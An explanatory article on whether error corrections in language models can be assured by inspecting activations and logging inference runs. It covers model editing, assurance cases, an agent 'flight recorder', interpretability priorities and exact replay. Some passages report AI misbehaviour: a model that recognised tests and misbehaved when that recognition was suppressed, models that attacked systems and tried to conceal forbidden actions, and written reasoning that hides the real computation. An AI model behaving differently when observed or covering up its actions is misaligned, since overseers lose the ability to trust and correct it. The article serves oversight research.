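# Inspecting the internal activations and logs of large language models to assure that errors have been corrected

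## What does it mean to correct an error in a language model, and why is one good answer not enough?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word given the words so far, then a program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Chat assistants and coding tools work this way, and they sometimes give wrong answers. After correcting an error, someone can check the fix by asking the same question again, but one good answer doesn't show whether the same error will come up on questions that nobody has asked. One proposed remedy is to record what the model computes on the way to an answer, keep logs that let an engineer rerun the computation, and use both to show that the cause of the error is gone.

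Suppose a nurse asks a model to convert 250 micrograms to milligrams. A milligram is 1,000 micrograms, so the right answer is 0.25, but the model answers 2.5, which is ten times too much. The nurse reports the error, the developer changes something, and the model now answers 0.25. Whether this change corrected the error depends on what produced the error and on what "corrected" means.

### From a question to an answer

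A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, or list of numbers, stored as a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The model looks up the vector for each input token and, in the simplest designs, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is one vector per token. In the original transformer of 2017, the ancestor of most current language models, each vector held 512 numbers.

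The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, count 12 in the small version of GPT-3 and 96 in the large one. Each block works on a token's vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. It compares a "query" vector computed from the current token with a "key" vector computed from each earlier one, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's content it adds to the current token's vector. The vector for "milligrams" can then carry information about "250" and "micrograms". The feedforward step then transforms the vector without reference to the other tokens.

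Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so after block ℓ the vector equals the starting embedding plus every update so far:

hₗ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₗ

where each Δ is what one block added. This running vector is the residual stream. In a model with 96 blocks it receives 192 additions per token, one from attention and one from the feedforward step in each block. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the consequence as a formal proposition: the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. Anyone who wants to know what passed between question and answer has good reason to look there.

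After the last block, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which a sampling step uses to pick a token. Suppose that where the figure should begin, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "2" and 0.4 to "0". On average, three runs in five will start the figure with "2", as in 2.5, and the other two with "0", as in 0.25. The chosen token is added to the input, and every later token depends on it.

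All the matrices in this account consist of weights. Training sets the weights, and the developer ships them. After training, they stay the same for every question from every user. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, with a new list for each token at each layer. A question about doses and a question about football therefore produce different activations from the same weights. Activations exist only during a run, unless somebody records them.

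### No line to fix

In ordinary software, the dose error would be in a specific line of a conversion routine that divides by 100, and an engineer would change the 100 to 1,000. Every conversion uses that line, so the fix would also correct amounts that nobody tested. The engineer could also search the code to find which other functions call the routine and might be affected by the change.

Unlike a conventional program, a trained network has no single line of code that developers can correct when it makes a mistake. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on model editing, drew this contrast in Stanford HAI's interview *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), saying that developers do not know which of a model's billions of parameters to change. Training computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight to make the right answer more likely, but the gradient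 does not identify which weights caused the error. Researchers have tried to locate errors more precisely. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which deals with models that write code, borrows fault localisation from software engineering to rank suspicious places, and examines whether the ranking helps with the repair that follows.

More than one fault could also explain the error. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of reasoning errors, that the same wrong answer can come from an unsupported premise, an invalid inference, the reuse of an earlier error, or a conflict between the answer and the model's own written reasoning. The network may be using 100 micrograms to the milligram, or it may have the right factor and misplace the decimal point. It may be copying a 2.5 from earlier in the conversation, or it may write out a correct calculation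 and then give a different figure at the end. These faults call for different repairs, but they all produce the answer "2.5".

### Ways to change the answer

Developers have several means of correcting a model, and they act on quite different things.

| Correction | What it changes | Applied to the dose error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or retrieved document | The input text, and through it the activations | "1 mg = 1,000 micrograms" stands above every question |
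| Outside filter or stored correction | Nothing in the model; a separate program overrides the answer | A rule matches "250 micrograms" and returns 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | Many or all of the weights, or a small added set | Further training on a few thousand worked conversions |
| Direct weight edit | One or a few selected matrices | A calculated change to one feedforward matrix |
| Intervention on activations | The residual stream during a run; the stored weights stay as they were | A fixed vector added at one layer on every run |

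*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to rigid weights. Text affects the model only while it is in the prompt. If the nurse corrects the model mid-conversation, the next answer may well be right, because the correction is now part of the input. A new conversation starts with the same weights but without the correction.

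Corrections made outside the model can be very crude. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) describes developers writing brittle regular expressions, rules that match set patterns of characters. Mitchell's group built a more flexible system, SERAC, which he compared to a notebook of corrections in a student's back pocket. SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and determines when to override it. He expected ten thousand notebook entries to interfere with each other less than ten thousand changes to the weights.

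Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. A direct edit is more selective. ROME, one of the best-known methods, replaces a single fact by adding a matrix of the form uvᵀ to one weight matrix, and MEMIT extends this approach to thousands of facts, as *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes.

The usual intervention on activations is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. It takes little compute and is easy to undo. Its drawback, according to *Scalpel and Brush*, is that it acts in every context, not only the relevant one, so a vector that pushes dose answers towards smaller numbers might push population figures the same way. Weight editing is closely related to steering, because each unit of a feedforward layer adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to how strongly the input activates that unit. Changing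 that direction in the weights therefore amounts to adding a steering vector only when the input activates the unit.

### Three claims about one correction

Suppose the developer has used one of these methods and the model answers 0.25. The statement "we have corrected it" could then mean any of the following:

- The case claim: this prompt now gets the right answer.
- The class claim: every conversion of this kind comes out right, whatever the amount and the wording.
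- The side-effect claim: nothing else got worse.

A case-level correction has been shown to work only on the reported input. A class-level correction works on every input where the same fault would appear. A correction has a side effect if it worsens behaviour it was not meant to change.

Quality managers in other industries make much the same distinctions. In the FDA's *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, a training talk from the US regulator of medical devices, Joe Tartal uses the example of a misspelled word on a slide. Changing the word is a correction. Finding out why misspellings get through and adding a spell-check to the routine is a corrective action. If the spell-check then starts altering other words, the fix has caused new errors, and manufacturers must check for that too. The international standard ISO 9000, quoted in ANSI's *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action*, defines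 corrective action in part as "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity". According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, US device rules have incorporated the standard's definitions by reference since February 2026. A glossary from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, adds that a nonconformity can have more than one cause, which fits the dose error well.

The case claim is the easy one, though a single good answer does not settle even that. With the probabilities supposed above, an untouched model starts towards 0.25 two times in five, so the nurse could ask again, get the right figure and credit a correction that did nothing. Twenty good answers in a row would be real evidence. An untouched model would manage that about once in ninety million attempts. (If the system always takes the most probable token, this particular problem goes away.)

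The claim that a whole class of errors has been corrected covers many more prompts. Asking about every whole number of micrograms from 1 to 999, in twenty phrasings and in each of the 119 languages and dialects on which Qwen3's developers trained it, would take about 2.4 million prompts, not counting decimals, typing errors or different text before the question. Mitchell described how an edit can be too narrow or too broad. A model edited to name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister might do so only for one exact wording, or it might also name him when someone asks about the prime minister of India. Edited models also tended to miss what follows from a new fact, such as who the prime minister's wife is. In the dose case, the follow-on question might be how many 0.5 mg tablets make up 250 micrograms. The answer is half a tablet, but a model that has only learned to produce "0.25 mg" for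 the original question may still answer five. Yu and colleagues similarly say that, in reasoning models, the acceptance of a local edit does not establish that the final outcome recovers.

The limits of the class are also unclear until someone knows the cause of the error. If the model has learned the wrong conversion factor between micrograms and milligrams, the class is those conversions. If it misplaces the decimal point, the class also includes litres, percentages and prices, and a thousand test questions about doses would miss most of it. This is probably the strongest reason to look inside the model, because anyone who tests only its behaviour has to guess where the class ends.

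The side-effect claim covers everything else the model does. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) includes it in the aim of knowledge editing, which is to update specific facts without degrading unrelated behaviour. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* reports that fine-tuning sometimes fixes bugs but introduces new ones. After a few thousand examples of dividing by 1,000, a model might start dividing where it should multiply. A correction can also satisfy some of the three claims but not others. A stored rule for the exact string "250 micrograms" satisfies the case claim and disturbs little else, but it does nothing for 300 micrograms. Heavy fine-tuning might fix the whole class but break something in another subject.

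### Assurance cases and certificates

Someone then has to decide whether the corrected model may go back into use. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. If the claim is about safety, it is usually called a "safety case". Engineering standards emphasize the setting. One standard, quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), requires that the system work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, cites another definition, which requires that outsiders be able to audit the case.

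*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claim, argument and evidence. For the dose error, the claim might be that this version of the model, in this hospital's ordering system, converts micrograms to milligrams correctly when staff ask in English. The evidence could be test runs, logs and readings of activations. The argument has to give reasons why that evidence bears on questions that nobody tried. The claim specifies the version because, as Lee and colleagues warn, an outside supplier may update the model underneath an application, and the application's owner has no control over this. A unit conversion has an agreed right answer, which evaluations of AI systems often lack, so this example is easier than most in that respect.

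An assurance case can support any of the three claims, and a hospital would presumably want all of them. A certificate is narrower. It is a proof or a statistical bound that covers a defined set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested. (Regulators also use the word for a document stating that a company conforms to a standard.) The case claim doesn't require a certificate, because the developer can rerun the prompt. Certificates mainly support the class claim, and they cover side effects only for behaviour that someone has listed in advance. A proof has to hold for every input in the set, while a statistical bound limits how often the model errs across it. Both require a written definition of the set, and "any wording" is not yet a definition. A developer might obtain a certificate for all whole amounts from 1 to 999 micrograms in twenty fixed phrasings, but it could still fail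 to cover a nurse who types "250 mcg in mg??".

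## Who proposes to look inside the model, and what do they expect from it?

Since before language models existed, engineers who build flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems have had to justify claims about situations that nobody could test. They do so largely by understanding the system's internal design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask what happens to that method when part of the system is a trained network. Their argument gives a reason to read the network's activations, but also a reason to doubt that reading them will be enough.

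### The safety engineers' argument

Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean justifying a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated bound. For example, aviation regulators want no catastrophic failure in the operating life of all aircraft of a given type, which is 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about ninety minutes each. This requires a failure rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Testing alone can't establish a rate that low. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. A billion hours of operation would therefore require about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century. The tests would also have to match real use, and conditions would have to stay the same afterwards.

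Traditional engineering gets the rest of its confidence from the design. Engineers examine how the parts work and fit together until they have good reason to believe the system has few or no faults, so each hour of testing justifies more confidence. If they are 95% confident that there are no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby also gather the evidence in stages. In the first year of service, when few copies are in use, the makers might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation, which 10,000 hours of tests without failure would supply. Safe operation in that year then supports the claim for the next.

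A trained network offers no such starting point, because its developers arrive at the weights by experiment, on a large but limited set of examples, and nobody can read the result as a design. *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, a shorter workshop paper by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), adds that formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, can verify small networks but not networks of the size that matters here. Large networks also lack a formal specification, so it isn't clear what a proof would have to show. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that avoiding faults cannot be the main strategy for AI components, and they consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

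How far the argument applies depends on the required bound on the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely class one failure in a thousand as weak assurance and one in a million as modest. Direct testing might establish the weak level, though they warn that even this is hard to do properly. That level may also be too weak for the nurse's hospital, because if staff there asked for 100,000 conversions a year, about 100 of the figures would be wrong.

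Inspection could change the premise that the model is opaque. If engineers could read from the weights and activations how the model converts micrograms to milligrams, they would have something like a design to examine, and the traditional reasoning would apply again. But Bloomfield and Rushby ask for near-complete understanding of how a critical system works, and a probe provides much less. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations, such as whether an answer is wrong.

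In dependability engineering, a fault is the cause of the trouble, an error is an incorrect value inside the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that people see. The "2.5" on the nurse's screen is a failure. Recording the activations is an attempt to find the error that came before it and trace that error to the fault.

### Guarding the network or vouching for it

Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect to understand the network, so they would trust it as little as possible, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Several layers of simpler systems guard against failures of the AI component, and engineers assure at least some of these guards by conventional means. For the dose question, a guard could be an ordinary program that reads the amount, divides by 1,000 and blocks any answer that differs from the result. The hospital's assurance case would then depend on a few lines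 of code that anyone can check. The same approach once let engineers use commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose supporters claim some assurance for the network itself, on grounds that can include careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. They object that such work often fails to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed to rule it out. But they see a spectrum of assurance cases that rely more or less on the network's own good behaviour, and they invite others to study the trustworthiness end. Inspecting activations mostly belongs there, as a way to justify relying more on the network.

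Guards work best when the system has a specific purpose. A guard that checks doses is easy to write, but the developers of a general-purpose model can't anticipate each hazard, because the model answers questions they never listed. Bloomfield and Rushby think general-purpose models can have only weak guards, for broad properties such as compliance with the law. That leaves many hazards for inspection to catch, if it can.

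The workshop paper goes further and says that language models have no model of the world at all, which makes them completely unpredictable. This seems too strong, and the paper allows that implicit models may emerge from the training data. The argument against vouching for the network doesn't depend on this claim. Even if a network contained an excellent implicit model of weights and measures, a hospital couldn't rely on that model for an assurance case unless someone could check it.

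### The debate over standards

Safety engineers also disagree about how urgent the problem is. In July 2025 the consultant Chambers (2025) argued in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, that neural networks were replacing hand-written code. He had been listening to Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Tesla's autopilot for five years and described how networks took over one function after another there, such as stitching the views from several cameras into a single image. Chambers called the replacement of code by language models in safety-critical systems "inexorable". He wrote that the frameworks engineers had spent fifty years on for assuring code were becoming irrelevant, and asked how engineers could now hope to guarantee the public's protection from harm.

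Ladkin (2025) replied in the same thread that this did not match the world he knew, and that the word "inexorable" was completely misplaced. Standards govern safety-critical code in most of the industries he works with: DO-178C in avionics, ISO 26262 in road vehicles, and IEC 61508 in process plants and much else. Nobody he knew who was working on the third edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet its Part 3, which covers software. He thought code written by a language model could not meet it either, since Part 3 alone has more than fifty documentation requirements.

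Chambers and Ladkin agree on more than the tone suggests. Chambers thinks the old frameworks cannot handle networks, and Ladkin reports that the people revising one of them think so too. They differ over whether industry will wait. Ladkin's evidence is good for sectors where products need government approval before use. It applies less to the nurse's case, because he excludes medical devices from the scope of IEC 61508 and a hospital might treat a general chat assistant as office software.

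Standards bodies are writing separate documents for AI. The first was a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and the use of AI to design safety functions. Ladkin called it a first attempt and published a critique. He described its successor, ISO/IEC 22440, as much more detailed. The successor is meant to set out how critical systems may use "encapsulated" networks, which are enclosed within a larger system. The *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, from the British standards body BSI, keeps the earlier report's scope, including conventional functions that guard an AI system, so the planned text includes the dependability perspective.

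This successor is still a draft. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance, as projects in May 2024. Voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, the latest step in ISO/IEC's project record. All three parts are to be technical specifications, which rank below full international standards.

There is even less guidance for the most capable general models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, offers to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards. It says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

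### A flight recorder for models

Investigators need records. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even an auxiliary function like logging may count as critical, because people depend on it after a failure. Their example is Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system. Its failures proved very hard to demonstrate conclusively, and they list the case among miscarriages of justice.

*The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, an essay that presents itself as a first research idea, extends this thought to activations. An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools, for example by running code or calling other services. The essay's recorder would keep the agent's exact input, its internal states, its actions, the scores from any outside checkers, and the technical setting, down to the hardware. Since full records of the internal states can reach gigabytes for a single query, the essay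 divides recording into four tiers:

| Tier | What the recorder keeps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run number, hash of the input, model version, results of outside checks | Routine operation |
| 1 | Strength of named features, or overall size of the activations, at each layer | A fingerprint of behaviour that shows drift |
| 2 | Averages, spreads or compressed versions of the residual stream | Detecting anomalies |
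| 3 | Every activation for the flagged part of a run | Reconstructing an incident |

A feature in this sense is a direction in activation space that represents a property people can name. The recorder would normally stay in a low tier. If a checker detected something suspicious, such as an attempt to reach sensitive data, the recorder would switch to full capture for the next several steps, as an aircraft's recorder might keep more detailed data during take-off and landing.

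The essay also proposes to save storage by recomputing activations when they are needed. Because a network's output follows from its weights and input, an engineer who has both can run the model again and obtain the same internal states, provided that the hardware reproduces the arithmetic exactly, which the essay concedes it may not. Tier 0 poses another difficulty because it keeps only a hash of the input, a short code computed from the text. A hash can confirm that two texts are identical, but nobody can recover the text from it, so rerunning the model would require the full input from another source. In a hospital, that input may include patient data, and the essay admits that activations can contain private information too.

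The trigger would probably have missed the dose error. An answer of 2.5 mg is not toxic or an obvious breach of policy, and a checker that could recognise it as wrong could also have blocked it. Once the nurse had complained, the recorder would help if the hospital had kept the full text and the developer still had that version of the model.

Two of the proposed uses apply directly to corrections. An engineer could replay the faulty run with one feature at half strength to test whether it contributed to the answer. The engineer could also compare runs from before and after fine-tuning to see which internal states had changed. This would be better evidence than a second answer alone, but it would cover only the recorded runs.

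A complete set of activations gives a fuller account of what an agent did, but someone has to interpret them and test that interpretation to learn why the agent did it. The essay therefore overstates what a recorder can do by promising that it would capture why an agent acted, where ordinary logs capture only what happened. The essay's goal, which it calls "trust by inspection", depends mostly on interpreting the recordings and testing those interpretations.

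### What laboratories and a government institute want from it

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks compute internally, and its leading industrial teams have adopted more modest goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it was turning from complete reverse-engineering, which it says still feels far out of reach, to problems it can work on with today's models. The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test whose result would change its mind about whether it was getting closer to the real goal.

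Nanda and colleagues came to this partly through disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which they spent much of 2024. These are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Researchers judged them by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals, but nobody knew how close the match had to be or what a given score made possible. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. Anyone hoping to assure a correction therefore has reason to distrust measures of a tool's quality that have no known connection to the job.

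Their leading example of success comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change of course, Nanda (2025) stresses that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

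Commenters criticized the post for opposite reasons. One argued that important science rarely begins with a plan for its use, and asked the others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world. Another had doubted the whole approach for years and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since described a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but over the past year has favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Among other things, the team aims to detect misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down;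 Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to establish what led to each incident. Henry (2026) makes a similar case in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, based on an incident in July 2026 after which outside investigators had to rely mainly on transcripts.

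Root-causing is the part of these programmes closest to the nurse's problem. But Lindsey's examples concern misconduct by agents, and a misplaced decimal point may leave quite different traces from an attempt to conceal something.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. That evidence can include activations but doesn't have to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor is currently often another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. The paper's tests of new models indicate that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.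 If so, that strengthens the case for reading activations, although the *Technical primer* cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

### Certifying a model or debugging it

Some researchers still defend the older hope of understanding a network completely and vouching for it on that basis. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, supports a long-term search for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one task. It is necessary if the behaviour stops without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. Gao expects this deeper understanding to hold up better when the model changes. The idea has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November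 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the interpretability company Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who argues that networks may be easier to read than most researchers have assumed.

For the dose error, success on these terms would mean explaining the model's whole method of conversion fully enough that an engineer could work out its answer for any amount. This would come close to the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby require.

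A more limited goal is to make models debuggable. The first step is localisation, which means finding the mechanism responsible for a fault on a bounded set of inputs, such as all whole amounts from 1 to 999 micrograms in twenty set phrasings. A strong localisation allows the engineer to search that set for counterexamples, which are prompts where the decimal point moves although the suspected mechanism is inactive, or where the mechanism is active and the answer is still right. The engineer then has to change the mechanism so that the fault disappears throughout the set and nothing else in it is damaged, and finally prove that this holds for every input in the set.

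Debuggability includes bounded certificates but not global proofs that a model will never produce harmful output. The argument against global proofs is that a large model has far too many possible inputs for any foreseeable method, even if someone could define "harmful output" precisely. Debuggability also does not involve searching for a single true cause, because a network can produce the same answer by several overlapping routes. Similarly, in ordinary software, engineers can prove that particular routines in a web browser handle memory safely and that a particular patch closes a hole, though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

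This seems the better target for a hospital, which needs to know about doses but doesn't need a theory of the whole model. It is still hard to reach, because the attention step in today's transformers is hard to analyze with the proof tools. Developers might have to redesign the network before it can be fully debuggable.

The pragmatic teams would accept less. DeepMind's researchers consider a method successful if it improves the result on a well-chosen task, even if they only partly understand the model. Anthropic's investigators would want to find the cause of the wrong dose, with enough evidence to explain it to outsiders. AISI judges a monitor by whether it catches the system doing something undesirable, so a monitor that stopped every "2.5" before it reached the nurse would pass even though the fault remained. Bloomfield and Rushby could accept that result too, if engineers had assured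 the monitor by conventional means. If the monitor were itself a language model, they would have to guard against its errors as well.

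## What do inference logs record, and can a run be replayed exactly?

To find a fault that a monitor covers up but doesn't fix, an engineer needs a record of the run, such as an inference log. The smallest logs keep only the input and output text, while the largest also keep the activations, as the top tier of the proposed flight recorder would.

| What the log keeps | What it can answer about the dose error | Rough size |
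|---|---|---|
| Text and tool calls | Did the wrong figure come from the prompt, a retrieved document or a calculator? | 4 bytes a token |
| Model version and settings | Which weights, instructions and sampling rules applied? | A few kilobytes a run |
| Token probabilities | Was "2" a narrow favourite over "0"? | 120 bytes a token for the 20 likeliest candidates |
| Written reasoning | What working did the model write before its answer? | 4 bytes a token |
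| Activations | What did each layer compute on the way to the answer? | 1.3 megabytes a token |

The logged text has to include everything the model read, including hidden instructions from the developer, documents that a search system fetched and results from tools. If an old chart note in the prompt contained "2.5 mg", the text may be enough to explain the error. A log of tool calls could show that the model sent the right amount to a calculator and then miscopied the result.

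Token probabilities are useful for judging a correction. Suppose a correction to the dose error lowers the probability of "2" from 0.6 to 0.4. The nurse will probably see the correct dose, 0.25, next time, but the model will still be wrong two times in five. If the correction lowers the probability to one in a million, the nurse will see the same answer, but the model will almost never make the error. A log of the probabilities shows this difference after a single run.

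Activations take up far more space. For a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, the sum is

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes a token. A run of 10,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes, against 40 kilobytes for its text. A hospital that asked for 100,000 conversions a year, at 200 tokens each, would fill about 26 terabytes. It could buy that much disk space, but this is a small customer with short questions, and the sum leaves out everything that the attention and feedforward steps compute before they add their updates. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which deals with checking the work of large AI services, calls storing all activations infeasible.

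### Why written reasoning is a poor substitute

Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this text is as easy to store as any other. A log might contain "250 ÷ 1,000 = 0.25" followed by the answer 2.5, which would suggest that the model had the right conversion factor. But the model generates the written steps one token at a time, just as it generates the answer, and this process does not guarantee that they describe what the layers did.

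If the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most 17 bits, while the residual stream behind that choice holds about 10.5 million. Most of those bits surely have nothing to do with the dose, but they leave plenty of room for a calculation that never appears in words, and attention can carry that calculation to later tokens. A model could arrive at 2.5 while processing the question and then write working that leads to that answer.

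Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test this is to take a question the model normally gets right and add a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a colleague got 2.5. If the model's answer changes to 2.5 and its reasoning doesn't mention the colleague, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Another way is to alter a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

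Written reasoning also seems to be becoming less informative, judging by the tests of Taylor and colleagues and by Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems without it. The reasoning text may be especially uninformative for an error like the nurse's, because a unit conversion needs little written working.

### Logging only what replay needs

The log can be much smaller if an engineer recomputes the activations from the stored tokens when somebody complains, as the flight-recorder essay proposed. The engineer can feed in the whole logged text, including the wrong "2.5", and the model processes it in one pass without having to pick the same words again. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*, a paper on checking runs this way, that such a pass often processes three to five times as many tokens a second as generating text does, because the model can work on many tokens in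 parallel.

Getting exactly the same numbers is harder. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same prompt through a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The software always chose the most probable token, which should have removed all randomness, but the runs produced 80 different outputs.

The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, and where it splits them depends on the software and the shape of the data. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and all the later text depends on that token.

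Servers handle several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests in the batch affects how the GPU splits its sums. The nurse's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. An older explanation attributed the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), found that a typical run usually contains no operations whose results depend on that order.

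Cankaya tested this on Nvidia GPUs with unmodified software. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except for some models with weights compressed to integers, whose software used an order-dependent operation. Results also matched across different units of the same GPU. The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their contents never did. Karvonen and colleagues are less confident that the contents have no effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because requests in a batch can compete for the same subnetwork.

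Besides the input, Cankaya would log:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format that the provider serves
- how the provider divides the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each step.

Most of this stays the same from one request to the next, and the batch size is one whole number per step. For a run of 10,000 tokens, the tokens and batch sizes take up at most about 80 kilobytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the activations. A server that mixes reading new prompts with generating text also has to log the lengths of the other requests. Reproducing the choice of words as well requires logging the sampling settings and the random seed.

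The activations of a Qwen model changed by 1–5% when Cankaya moved from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. That change would probably not hide a model's firm belief in the wrong conversion factor, but it could matter if "2" and "0" were nearly tied, or if a probe's score were close to the threshold for raising an alarm.

An engineer may not need the original type of GPU to replay a run. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of a small Qwen model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers on a 4,000-token input. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which the program doesn't yet handle, though Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

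Exact agreement also lets the engineer check the replay by comparing hashes. The provider stores a hash of the last layer's activations at the last token, and if the replay produces the same hash, the whole computation before it almost certainly matched too. Providers can make exact agreement easier to achieve by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS added such routines to SGLang, its software for serving models. According to Cankaya, an early version of this approach reduced throughput by about 20%, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the routines in its V4 models.

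### Checking that the stated model produced the log

A replay also needs the right weights, and the version number in a log is only the provider's claim about which weights it used. Karvonen and colleagues recount tests of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools. They also describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so that English prompts sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. The bug went undetected for weeks. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a deliberate change described in the June 2026 system card for Anthropic's Fable, which stated that the model's behaviour would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. In each case, a log could have contained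 the correct model name despite the difference in behaviour.

DiFR is meant to catch unannounced changes without requiring exact replay. In the version that checks tokens, the provider and the checker agree on a random seed. The sampling software uses the seed to draw a random number g for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature T, which sets how random the output is, and adds the result to the model's score ℓ for that token. The highest total wins. Since the checker has the same seed, it can compute which token should have won and how far the logged token fell short:

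δ = (ℓ[expected] + T·g[expected]) − (ℓ[logged] + T·g[logged])

The gap δ is zero when the two tokens match, which happened for over 98% of tokens in the experiments. An occasional gap of 0.01 might come from rounding, while frequent gaps of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings.

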